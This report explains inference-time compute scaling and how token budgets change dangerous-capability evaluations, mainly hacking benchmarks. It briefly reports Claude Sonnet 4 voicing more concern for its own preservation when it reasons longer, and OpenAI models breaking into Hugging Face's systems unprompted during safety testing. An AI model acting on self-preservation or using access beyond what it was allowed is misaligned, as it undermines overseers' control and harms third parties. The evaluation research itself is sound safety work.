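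Repeated sampling can find a correct answer only if the model has a realistic chance of writing one. With 10,000 attempts, a small Google model's success rate on competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, but all eight models in the Pythia family, which were trained on less code, still solved none.

The user also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. On competition mathematics, the share of problems for which one of Meta's Llama 3 models produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a scoring model chose the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A correct answer that appears once in thousands of attempts cannot win a majority vote. Brown's later work on software did better by combining model-written tests with a model acting as judge. With ten candidates,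 this closed about half the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice.

### Searching over partial answers

Repeated sampling uses compute to finish answers even when they went wrong at the start. Tree search scores partial answers, so the software can drop weak ones early. Snell and colleagues tested this on 500 competition mathematics problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2. Their scorer was a process reward model, a network that estimates after each step how likely the solution is to end correctly. To train it, they used the language model to complete partial solutions many times and recorded how often the result was right. The scorer has the same role as AlphaZero's value estimate.

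Their beam search, here with a width of 16 candidates, works as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best four.
3. The language model writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. Scoring and continuing alternate until the solutions are complete or the search reaches 40 rounds.
5. The software adds up the scores of all solutions that end in the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

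A variant called lookahead search is closer to Monte Carlo tree search. Before the scorer rates a step, the language model writes up to k further steps, and the scorer then rates the point they reach. This multiplies the compute by k + 1.

With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N, which samples N complete answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Beam search lost its advantage as the budget grew to 256 candidates, and often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search was generally worse than both for the same compute. On easy problems, using more compute for beam search lowered accuracy because the search found steps that the scorer overrated. Beam search consistently helped on fairly hard problems, but no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

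Snell and colleagues also trained a model to revise its own answers, using examples with up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. At inference time, they extended the chain to 64 revisions by showing the model only its latest four attempts. Accuracy rose gradually along the chain, but the model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the software had to choose the best answer from the whole chain. Accuracy was highest with a single chain on easy problems and with several parallel chains on hard ones.

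Choosing the method to suit a problem's difficulty could match the performance of best-of-N with a quarter of the compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256. That saving excludes the compute needed to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem in these experiments.

Compute is also a poor guide to waiting time. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning used fewer tokens than majority voting on competition mathematics, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because its attempts run at the same time.

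### Agents that outlast their context

In an agent, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the result before choosing its next command. Brown describes an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that sometimes repeated this cycle hundreds of times before submitting a correct fix to a program.

The context window, which is the most text a model can read at once, limits how long this can go on. Many scaffolds get round the limit by having the model summarise its own work:

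1. The agent works until its record of commands, results and reasoning nearly fills the window.
2. The scaffold tells the model to write a summary of the goal, the progress so far, the approaches that failed and the next steps.
3. The scaffold starts a new context that contains only the original task and the summary.
4. The agent continues from there and reopens saved files when it needs details.

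With a window of 200,000 tokens and summaries of 5,000, a run of 5 million tokens would need about 26 contexts. Summaries also save compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* puts the compute for one token at roughly 2N + 2 × L × d × n, where N is the number of weights, L the number of layers, d the width of the part of the network that looks back over the text, and n the length of that text. Summarizing lowers n, which reduces the second term. But the agent can lose whatever the summary leaves out, and a mistake in the summary affects all the work that follows.

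The amount of compute the longest runs use is hard to establish. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. On the day of the announcement, Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) noted that Alpöge had not disclosed how much computing power the proof took.

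The length of the proof gives a rough idea of how many tokens it took to produce. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof has 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a version in ordinary mathematical prose runs to about 60,000 pages. If a line averages ten tokens, writing the Lean file once would take 170 million tokens, or 34 times the largest budget in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues. Failed attempts would raise the total, and any lines that ordinary software generated would lower it.

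### How much training the extra compute can replace

Villalobos and Atkinson extended the Hex experiments in a 2023 Epoch AI report, where they also estimated how much training compute could be replaced with extra inference in language models.

| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those that need particular facts or very specific skills | about 1 order of magnitude | 1–2 orders |
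| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | about 2 orders | 2–3 orders |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 3–4 orders | 5–6 orders |

Six orders of magnitude means a million times more compute per answer. The estimate for answers that are easy to check comes mainly from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for competitive programming, with no limit on submissions. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs, chosen from a larger number of samples, extra inference compute replaced only about one order of magnitude of training compute, and this took 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

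Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the largest figures because they had extended their curve over twice the range of the data, and because additional samples eventually stopped helping on an easier mathematics benchmark. They expected that few economically important tasks could be checked so easily, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. Hacking matters a great deal to an overseer because an attacker can often tell immediately whether an attempt to break in has worked.

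Snell and colleagues made a direct comparison between a small model with extra inference compute and a model with about 14 times as many weights that answered each question once. Pre-training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token of training data, and inference takes about 2 per weight for each token processed. If M is the ratio of the two models' sizes and R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number in its training data, both options use the same total compute when the small model's inference compute rises by a factor of

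M + 3(M − 1)/R

With M = 14, the small model can use about 258 times its normal inference compute under light use (R = 0.16), but only about 16 times under heavy use (R = 22). The small model therefore tended to do better on easy and medium problems or under light use, and the large one on hard problems or under heavy use. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported that a model with a billion weights and a well-chosen search beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 competition problems. The best search method depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

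The rate at which inference can replace training also affects how a developer should divide its compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that if β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of inference compute, total compute is lowest when a share α/(α + β) goes to training. If they trade one for one, training and inference over the model's whole life should each get half. If saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes two of inference, training should get two thirds. As long as the trade-off holds, neither should get ten times as much compute as the other.

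A more recent paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), compared published benchmark runs of reasoning models released up to 2026. The work was part of a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. For each half-year's releases, average scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, although on most benchmarks that number grew over time.

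The plateaus are weaker evidence than they appear, because the models at the high-token end of each curve often differ from those at the low end. The curves therefore do not show how one model would perform with more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also notes that the analysis omits repeated sampling with selection, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest gains.

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute can substitute for one order of magnitude of training compute, but the token counts behind this estimate give a lower figure. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations used 1.6 million tokens over the whole benchmark, while models trained with about 10^25 used 111,300. The ratio is 14.4, or about 1.16 orders of magnitude.

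That figure is uncertain because the curves average the ten highest-scoring models in each group, and the groups can differ in release date and training methods as well as in compute. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because larger models use more compute per token. If a developer spent ten times the training compute by increasing weights and data in equal proportion, the larger model would have about 3.2 times as many weights. The ratio in inference compute would then be about 4.5, or only 0.66 of an order of magnitude.

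gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released both on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much training compute but uses only about 1.4 times as many weights for each token. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as steeply with extra tokens as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens. Each slope comes from only two settings of reasoning effort, so the exact ratios mean little. The general pattern agrees with the chess results, in which the better network gained more from the same extra search. A smaller model may be unable to catch up by reasoning for longer, especially on hard tasks.

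### Reinforcement learning or longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning improves a model's answers and also makes them longer, so some of the apparent effect of training may come from the extra tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to training and half to extra tokens by comparing a base model with a reasoning model whose thinking mode was off. But the reasoning model still wrote answers about twice as long as the base model's.

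In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used the same data to correct for this. Ord drew a line through Claude Sonnet 3.7's scores at different token counts, then measured how far below the line its presumed base model, an updated Sonnet 3.5, scored at the base model's token count. That gap is the gain from training when answers are the same length. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer answers.

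| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The estimate covers one pair of models from one company. It also treats the trend as a straight line, which cannot hold near 0% or 100%, though Ord found that a curved fit still gave longer reasoning the larger share. A more basic problem is that the two causes work together. On the hardest MATH problems, reinforcement learning let the model make good use of traces up to 30 times as long. The 28 points therefore measure what the trained model loses when it has to be brief, and do not show that the base model could have gained as much from the same number of tokens.

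Ord noted that the training line in the o1 charts is half as steep as the inference line, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Later models seemed to fit this pattern. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar factor, though Ord had to infer how much training it received. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning had been an efficient use of compute only because it started from such a low level, and that further gains would depend mostly on longer reasoning, which adds to the user's cost every time.

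Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord was right about longer outputs but had probably overstated the lasting cost and how poor the returns to training are. The figure of 10,000 comes from a few points on charts without full labels, and better training algorithms can more than double the slope. Reinforcement learning has also enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference.

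Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI added that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones, which would make the price decline look faster than it is.

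The two positions are compatible, since Ord's is about the newest abilities and Epoch AI's is about the price of existing ones. Together they imply that some abilities will first appear only in expensive runs and become affordable later. At the fastest price decline Epoch AI considers, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

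More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find such cases. In the simplest, the model must count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant statements about probabilities or irrelevant computer code.

With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematical distractions and to about 80% with the code. In its reasoning traces, the model tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and sometimes considered the simple answer before returning to the distraction. OpenAI's o3 resisted most distractions but did worse when the question resembled a famous paradox, apparently because it treated an easy question as a hard one.

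Models made different errors on other tasks. When they predicted students' grades without examples, longer reasoning led several of them from sensible assumptions to misleading patterns, and adding a few worked examples largely corrected this. When a model answered the same logic puzzle more than once, and the puzzle had many interlocking clues, its longer answers tended to be less accurate.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one set of tests they asked models for more or less reasoning, and the results are fairly direct evidence that length itself causes errors. In the other they had each model answer five times and ranked the answers by length. The steepest fall in accuracy, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek's R1 with five distractions, appeared only in the second set. The extra length there may be a result of errors rather than their cause, since a model may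 write more once its reasoning has gone wrong.

Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high however long the models reasoned, so these failures are exceptions to the general trend. Gema and colleagues also asked the models about their attitudes, and Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned for longer. The questions did not test whether it would act differently.

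## Testing a model whose ability depends on its budget

Most capability tests run a model at one budget and report one score. When a run fails, the score does not show whether the model was taking the wrong approach, gave up, or ran out of tokens while still making progress. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

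Low budget limits mattered little when models lost track of long tasks anyway. AISI says this changed for hacking around November 2025, when models began to make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

### From one score to a curve

The alternative is to let every run continue to a large cap, note when it succeeds, and plot the share of successful runs against the tokens spent. McFadyen and colleagues define this curve as follows. Let s_i be the final score of run i, which is 1 if any of its answers was correct and 0 otherwise. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. Then

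S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

y(t) = the average of S_i(t) over all runs

Suppose a tester runs a model five times with a cap of 10 million tokens per run, and three runs succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 7 million tokens. The success rate is 20% for caps from 0.4 million tokens, 40% from 2 million and 60% from 7 million. A tester who capped the same runs at 1 million tokens would have reported 20%.

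If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score there is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling of tokens by log10(2), about 0.301, gives g, the gain per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when g is below 1 percentage point, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

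METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, points out in a review of such measures that a single score is enough when the curve flattens early. Otherwise the best summary depends on what the tester wants to know. The score at a fixed cost is useful for comparing models. The cost of reaching a fixed score shows how accessible an ability is, but it is undefined for a model that never reaches that score. The score at the plateau shows the most that extra spending can achieve, but some curves don't level off within any budget a tester can afford.

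### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues ran three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's results from two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models. One test, Cyber CTFs, has 71 separate tasks in which the agent must find a hidden string by breaking through some form of protection. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

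Budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. The estimate above of roughly 170 million tokens for the Lean file of the Riemann proof is 34 times the smaller budget but only 1.7 times the larger.

A run on the five main benchmarks went like this:

1. The model worked on the task in a standard scaffold. When the text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier part.
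2. The model submitted an answer. In one condition it learned whether the answer was right, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench. In the other it learned only that the software had saved the answer.
3. A prompt invited the model to refine the answer or try a different approach, up to 999 times.
4. The run ended at the token cap, after a submission that the software had confirmed as fully correct, or when another model judged that the last three or more answers were equivalent.

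Each model made five runs per task in each condition. The table gives the average gain beyond the budgets that other testers typically use, with the study's margins. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
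| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget. The benchmark appears to have little room for improvement only because that budget was 1.4 times the usual one. The usual budget of 7.3 million tokens also corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this work, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million.

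The hacking results are the most relevant to safety. On Cyber CTFs, all ten models were still improving by more than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the cap of 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest of the five) at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview (the newest) after completing most of the attack.

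A model's score also depends on how the tester divides the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, and on HealthBench from 50.1% to 78.4%. On the other three benchmarks it added only 3 to 6 points, and it began to help only near the cap, because each run needed millions of tokens to make progress. More compute therefore seems to do little for HealthBench scores in one long run, but to raise them substantially when spread over ten attempts.

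### Newer models and harder tasks

McFadyen and colleagues separately measured three ways a newer model can do better. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty.

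| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

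Reach improved on every benchmark, reliability on five and efficiency on four. The efficiency figures could understate progress, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model could solve, the pattern was similar. On Cyber CTFs, the token saving was 60%, compared with 75% without that restriction.

A small token budget is enough to show that a newer model solves the same tasks more efficiently. But the tasks that newer models have become able to solve often take many tokens, so a test with a small budget misses them. A test with a fixed cap can therefore miss more of each new generation's ability.

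AISI found this effect in its estimates of time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The growth trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so an agency that tested only at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

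These curves rise partly because longer tasks take more work. AISI compared the human time for each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. Doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by roughly 1.6 to 2. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the compute that a larger task needs from true inference scaling, in which more compute makes a model better at the same task. A software project needs at least enough tokens to write out the code. Extra tokens beyond that minimum may still help, but each adds less. For easily checked work, Redwood Research gives the example that eight times the compute might double the time horizon. In AISI's hacking tests, 20 times the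 tokens made the horizon seven times longer. This is a much larger gain relative to the increase in tokens, which suggests that the smaller budget was often too small to finish the work.

### Weak points in the evidence

The FrontierMath result comes from 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half more problems solved on average. The problems are also public, and newer models may have seen some in training. The result supports the claim that extra tokens can help with hard mathematics but is too imprecise to show how much.

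The scoring is generous because it counts a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. A user who cannot tell which answer is right would get results in line with the lower scores. In a small pilot, a model acting as judge recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

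Feedback had its clearest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. Models that were told whether each answer was right gained 25.2 points between first submission and best result, compared with 9.3 points for models that were not told. Results with feedback are realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. They may overstate what a model can do towards building a biological weapon, because checking a step may take slow and expensive laboratory work.

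The large HealthBench gain from ten separate attempts may be partly measurement error. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers, and the differences between its grades and the consensus of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24. The threshold for success was 0.38. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors go in both directions and cancel out, but they do not cancel when only the best of ten grades counts. If the errors were normally distributed, an answer worth 0.20 would pass by luck about 23% of the time. If they were also independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time. The actual errors cluster on particular questions, so the inflation is smaller. Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem, since the same grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

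The low-budget end of the curves is uncertain too. McFadyen and colleagues read the curve off the long runs instead of running the models again with smaller caps. METR notes that an agent may work differently if it is told to expect a short run. A model told it had only 1 million tokens might work faster and do better at that budget than the curve suggests, and the curve would then overstate the gain from a larger budget. METR does not know how large this effect is.

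Other features of the study probably make its scores too low. It used one simple scaffold, without specialised tools or verifier-guided search, so a determined user could get better results.

More tokens do not always help, even in hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one of two models tested on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, regularly ran out of tokens, yet a much larger budget barely raised its success rate. The other model usually gave up long before the limit. A tester therefore cannot tell whether the cap is too low by counting the runs that hit it, and has to check whether the success rate rises with the budget.

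*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares attack with defence. Success rose with spending on Cybench, an offensive benchmark, but extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a defensive one. If that pattern held widely, larger budgets would favour attackers, but one benchmark of each kind is too little evidence to show that it does.

### Estimating when a model becomes dangerous

A tester can use a curve of success rate against budget to estimate the budget at which a model would cross a danger level. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it succeeds in 50% of runs on a set of hacking tasks. The developer runs the model five times on each of 80 tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. Of the 400 runs, 152 (38%) have succeeded by 25 million tokens and 164 (41%) by 50 million.

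- Slope at the cap: g = (41 − 38) / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase.
- Distance to the danger level: 50 − 41 = 9 points, which takes 9/10 = 0.9 of a tenfold increase on the logarithmic scale.
- Estimated budget: 50 million × 10^0.9, or about 400 million tokens.

The slope depends on only 12 runs that succeeded between 25 and 50 million tokens. With so few, the expected number of successes could plausibly be as low as 6 or as high as 20, which would put the estimate anywhere from about 170 million to 3.2 billion tokens. The true uncertainty is larger, because five runs on the same task are more alike than runs on five different tasks.

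The line may also not stay straight. AISI found that each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points on its hacking tasks, but only up to the budgets it tested. On Humanity's Last Exam, the curves of five of the six models flattened before the cap when the models had no feedback. A curve can also steepen once the budget is large enough for a whole group of long tasks. Tasks that no run has solved, which may well include the most dangerous ones, add nothing to the curve, so it can't be used to predict when a model will solve them.

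The estimate of 400 million tokens is therefore a good reason to run a larger test or add safeguards early, but it does not show that the model is safe at 300 million. A flat curve does not show safety either, because a better scaffold or many separate attempts might make it rise again.

### Whose budget to test

The right budget depends on who might misuse the model and how much they could spend. In AISI's March tests, a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At the same price per token, the 400-million-token run in the example would cost less than $500. An ordinary criminal could afford that for a valuable target, so even a test that covers only criminals needs a larger budget than many testers use.

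According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), a typical safety test costs under $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. That is more than 100,000 times as much, far too large a gap to cover by extrapolating from test results. The state could also divide the money among many separate attempts, such as 20,000 runs at $500 each. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into a particular system on each independent run, the state would have an 86% chance of at least one success, while a tester who made five runs would almost certainly see none.

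The developer has the largest budget, since it owns or rents the computers and can run unreleased models. This budget is the right one for judging whether a model could automate AI research or sabotage the company's work. A test at the public product's limits would provide little evidence of either.

Testing a model at small budgets is still useful. McFadyen and colleagues point out that these tests show what people with few resources can do, and an ability that costs $1 to use can spread much further than one that costs $10,000. Testing across the whole range of budgets can show both this and what the model can do with more money.

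### How developers handle inference budgets

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 describes some of its thresholds by the user's resources. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns help to people with basic technical backgrounds, while the one for new weapons concerns help to a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Anthropic does not specify how much of that money the team would spend on inference.

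Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closer to setting an inference budget. One way to reach it is to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A system that could do the work only at 20 times their cost would not meet this condition, but might later if prices fell. Anthropic says it cannot yet describe in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

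OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" before release. Its thresholds describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat, but don't specify how much inference compute it can use. Two testers could therefore apply the same threshold to the same weights with different compute budgets and reach opposite conclusions.

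OpenAI partly allows for this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, notes that OpenAI treats the result of any one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. OpenAI also plans to combine frequent tests that take few resources with rarer, more thorough ones. According to the commentary, the framework gives no details of the capability tests.

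Developers assign risk levels to models rather than to combinations of model and budget. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies the flagship model Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Applying safeguards to all three is a sensible precaution if a cheaper model might match Sol when given more tokens. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the EU AI Act, relies on legal compute thresholds.

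Published results often leave out the information needed to judge whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on their benchmarks, including research papers, leaderboards, company announcements and system cards from 2026. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 57 gave no cost limit and 34 did not state how many runs the model made per task. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave none of this information for TerminalBench, whereas Anthropic reported 1 million tokens per task for Claude Mythos Preview. The unreported budgets may still have been large enough.

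In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown proposed that developers report how performance changes with compute and revise their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. A minimal version would add to each risk threshold the budget per attempt, the number of attempts, and the feedback the model receives.

### When a full test costs too much

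Individual runs are still fairly cheap, but a reliable test needs many. At AISI's average of $10 per run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 for one model. If costs rose in proportion to the budget, the same test would cost around $28,000 at 400 million tokens and about $71,000 at a billion. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

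Some testers also say they are getting far less time to study models before release, while the cost of compute is rising, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The tests themselves can be dangerous. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing in July 2026. Longer runs with more tools need stronger isolation, which adds to the cost.

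Irregular suggests choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A tester gets the most successes for the money at the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

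However, that point can be too low for a safety test. Suppose ten runs cost $2 each at a small cap and two succeed, for $10 per success. At a larger cap, ten runs cost $10 each and four succeed, for $25 per success. The small cap is cheaper per success, but the larger one doubles the success rate, and an attacker with a valuable target would pay the difference.

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are found by raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks. Testers can save money by giving every task a moderate budget first and reserving the longest runs for unsolved tasks on which the model is still making progress. Partial scores help identify these tasks. The Last Ones records how many of its 32 steps an agent has completed, so testers can see improvement long before any agent completes the whole attack. AISI has also released optstop, an open-source tool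 meant to direct evaluation compute where it is most useful.

These methods reduce the cost of testing, but none replaces the expensive runs. AISI lists as an open question whether low-budget runs can predict high-budget performance. Until that is answered, a developer that cannot afford to test at a plausible attacker's budget has no measurement of what that attacker could do, and should account for that uncertainty when choosing safeguards.

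### When to retest the same weights

A safety result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. The developer may raise the token limit, lower the price, or add a scaffold with better memory. Outsiders may build a tool that gives the model feedback on whether its attempts worked. *The Inference Gap* describes this problem as "evaluation staleness" and calls for evaluations that take the inference budget into account.

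The slope of the curve can be used to estimate roughly when an attacker could afford to reach the danger level. In the hacking example, each doubling of the affordable budget adds about 3 points, and the model is 9 points below that level. An attacker who could just afford 50 million tokens per run would therefore reach it after prices had fallen by a factor of eight. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimated that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, and at that rate an eightfold fall would take about 11 to 15 months. That estimate includes savings from switching to newer, more efficient models, so the price of running the same weights may fall more slowly. However, a new scaffold could close the 9-point gap immediately.

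Because the slope is uncertain, it would be safer to retest whenever the affordable budget doubles or a major new scaffold appears than to wait for the estimated date. Models with flat curves could go longer between tests. If a retest finds a problem, a company that runs the model on its own computers can lower the token limit or withdraw access. It can't do this once anyone can download the weights, so those models need the high-budget test before release.

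## What happens when search selects against an imperfect check

A search returns the answer its verifier scores highest, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the verifier is wrong about it. Each additional candidate therefore adds a chance of finding a solution, but also of introducing a mistake the verifier misses.

### Sampling until the verifier accepts

The simplest case is a system that writes answers until one passes a check, such as a set of unit tests. Suppose that a share p of the model's answers is right, that all right answers pass, and that a share f of the wrong ones also passes. Of all the answers the model writes, a share p is right and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

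p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a verifier catches 98% of wrong answers, so f = 0.02. If half of the model's answers are right, an accepted answer is right with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01), or 98%. On a harder task, where p = 0.01, that probability falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0198), or 34%. Wrong answers are 99 times as common as right ones on this task, so the 2% that the verifier accepts outnumber the right answers.

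The formula does not include the number of attempts. The table shows what happens on the harder task as the system gets more attempts.

| Attempts allowed | No answer accepted | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 74% | 9% | 17% |
| 100 | 5% | 32% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 34% | 66% |

With one attempt, the system nearly always reports that it has found nothing, whereas with 1,000 it always returns an answer, which is wrong two thirds of the time. The pass@k measure would still count those 1,000 attempts as near-certain success, because at least one of them is almost sure to be right.

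When tasks vary in difficulty, accepted answers become less reliable as the budget grows. If half the tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, 94% of accepted answers are right with a budget of one attempt per task, and 67% with a budget of 100. Easy tasks usually get an accepted answer early, so later acceptances come mostly from the hard ones.

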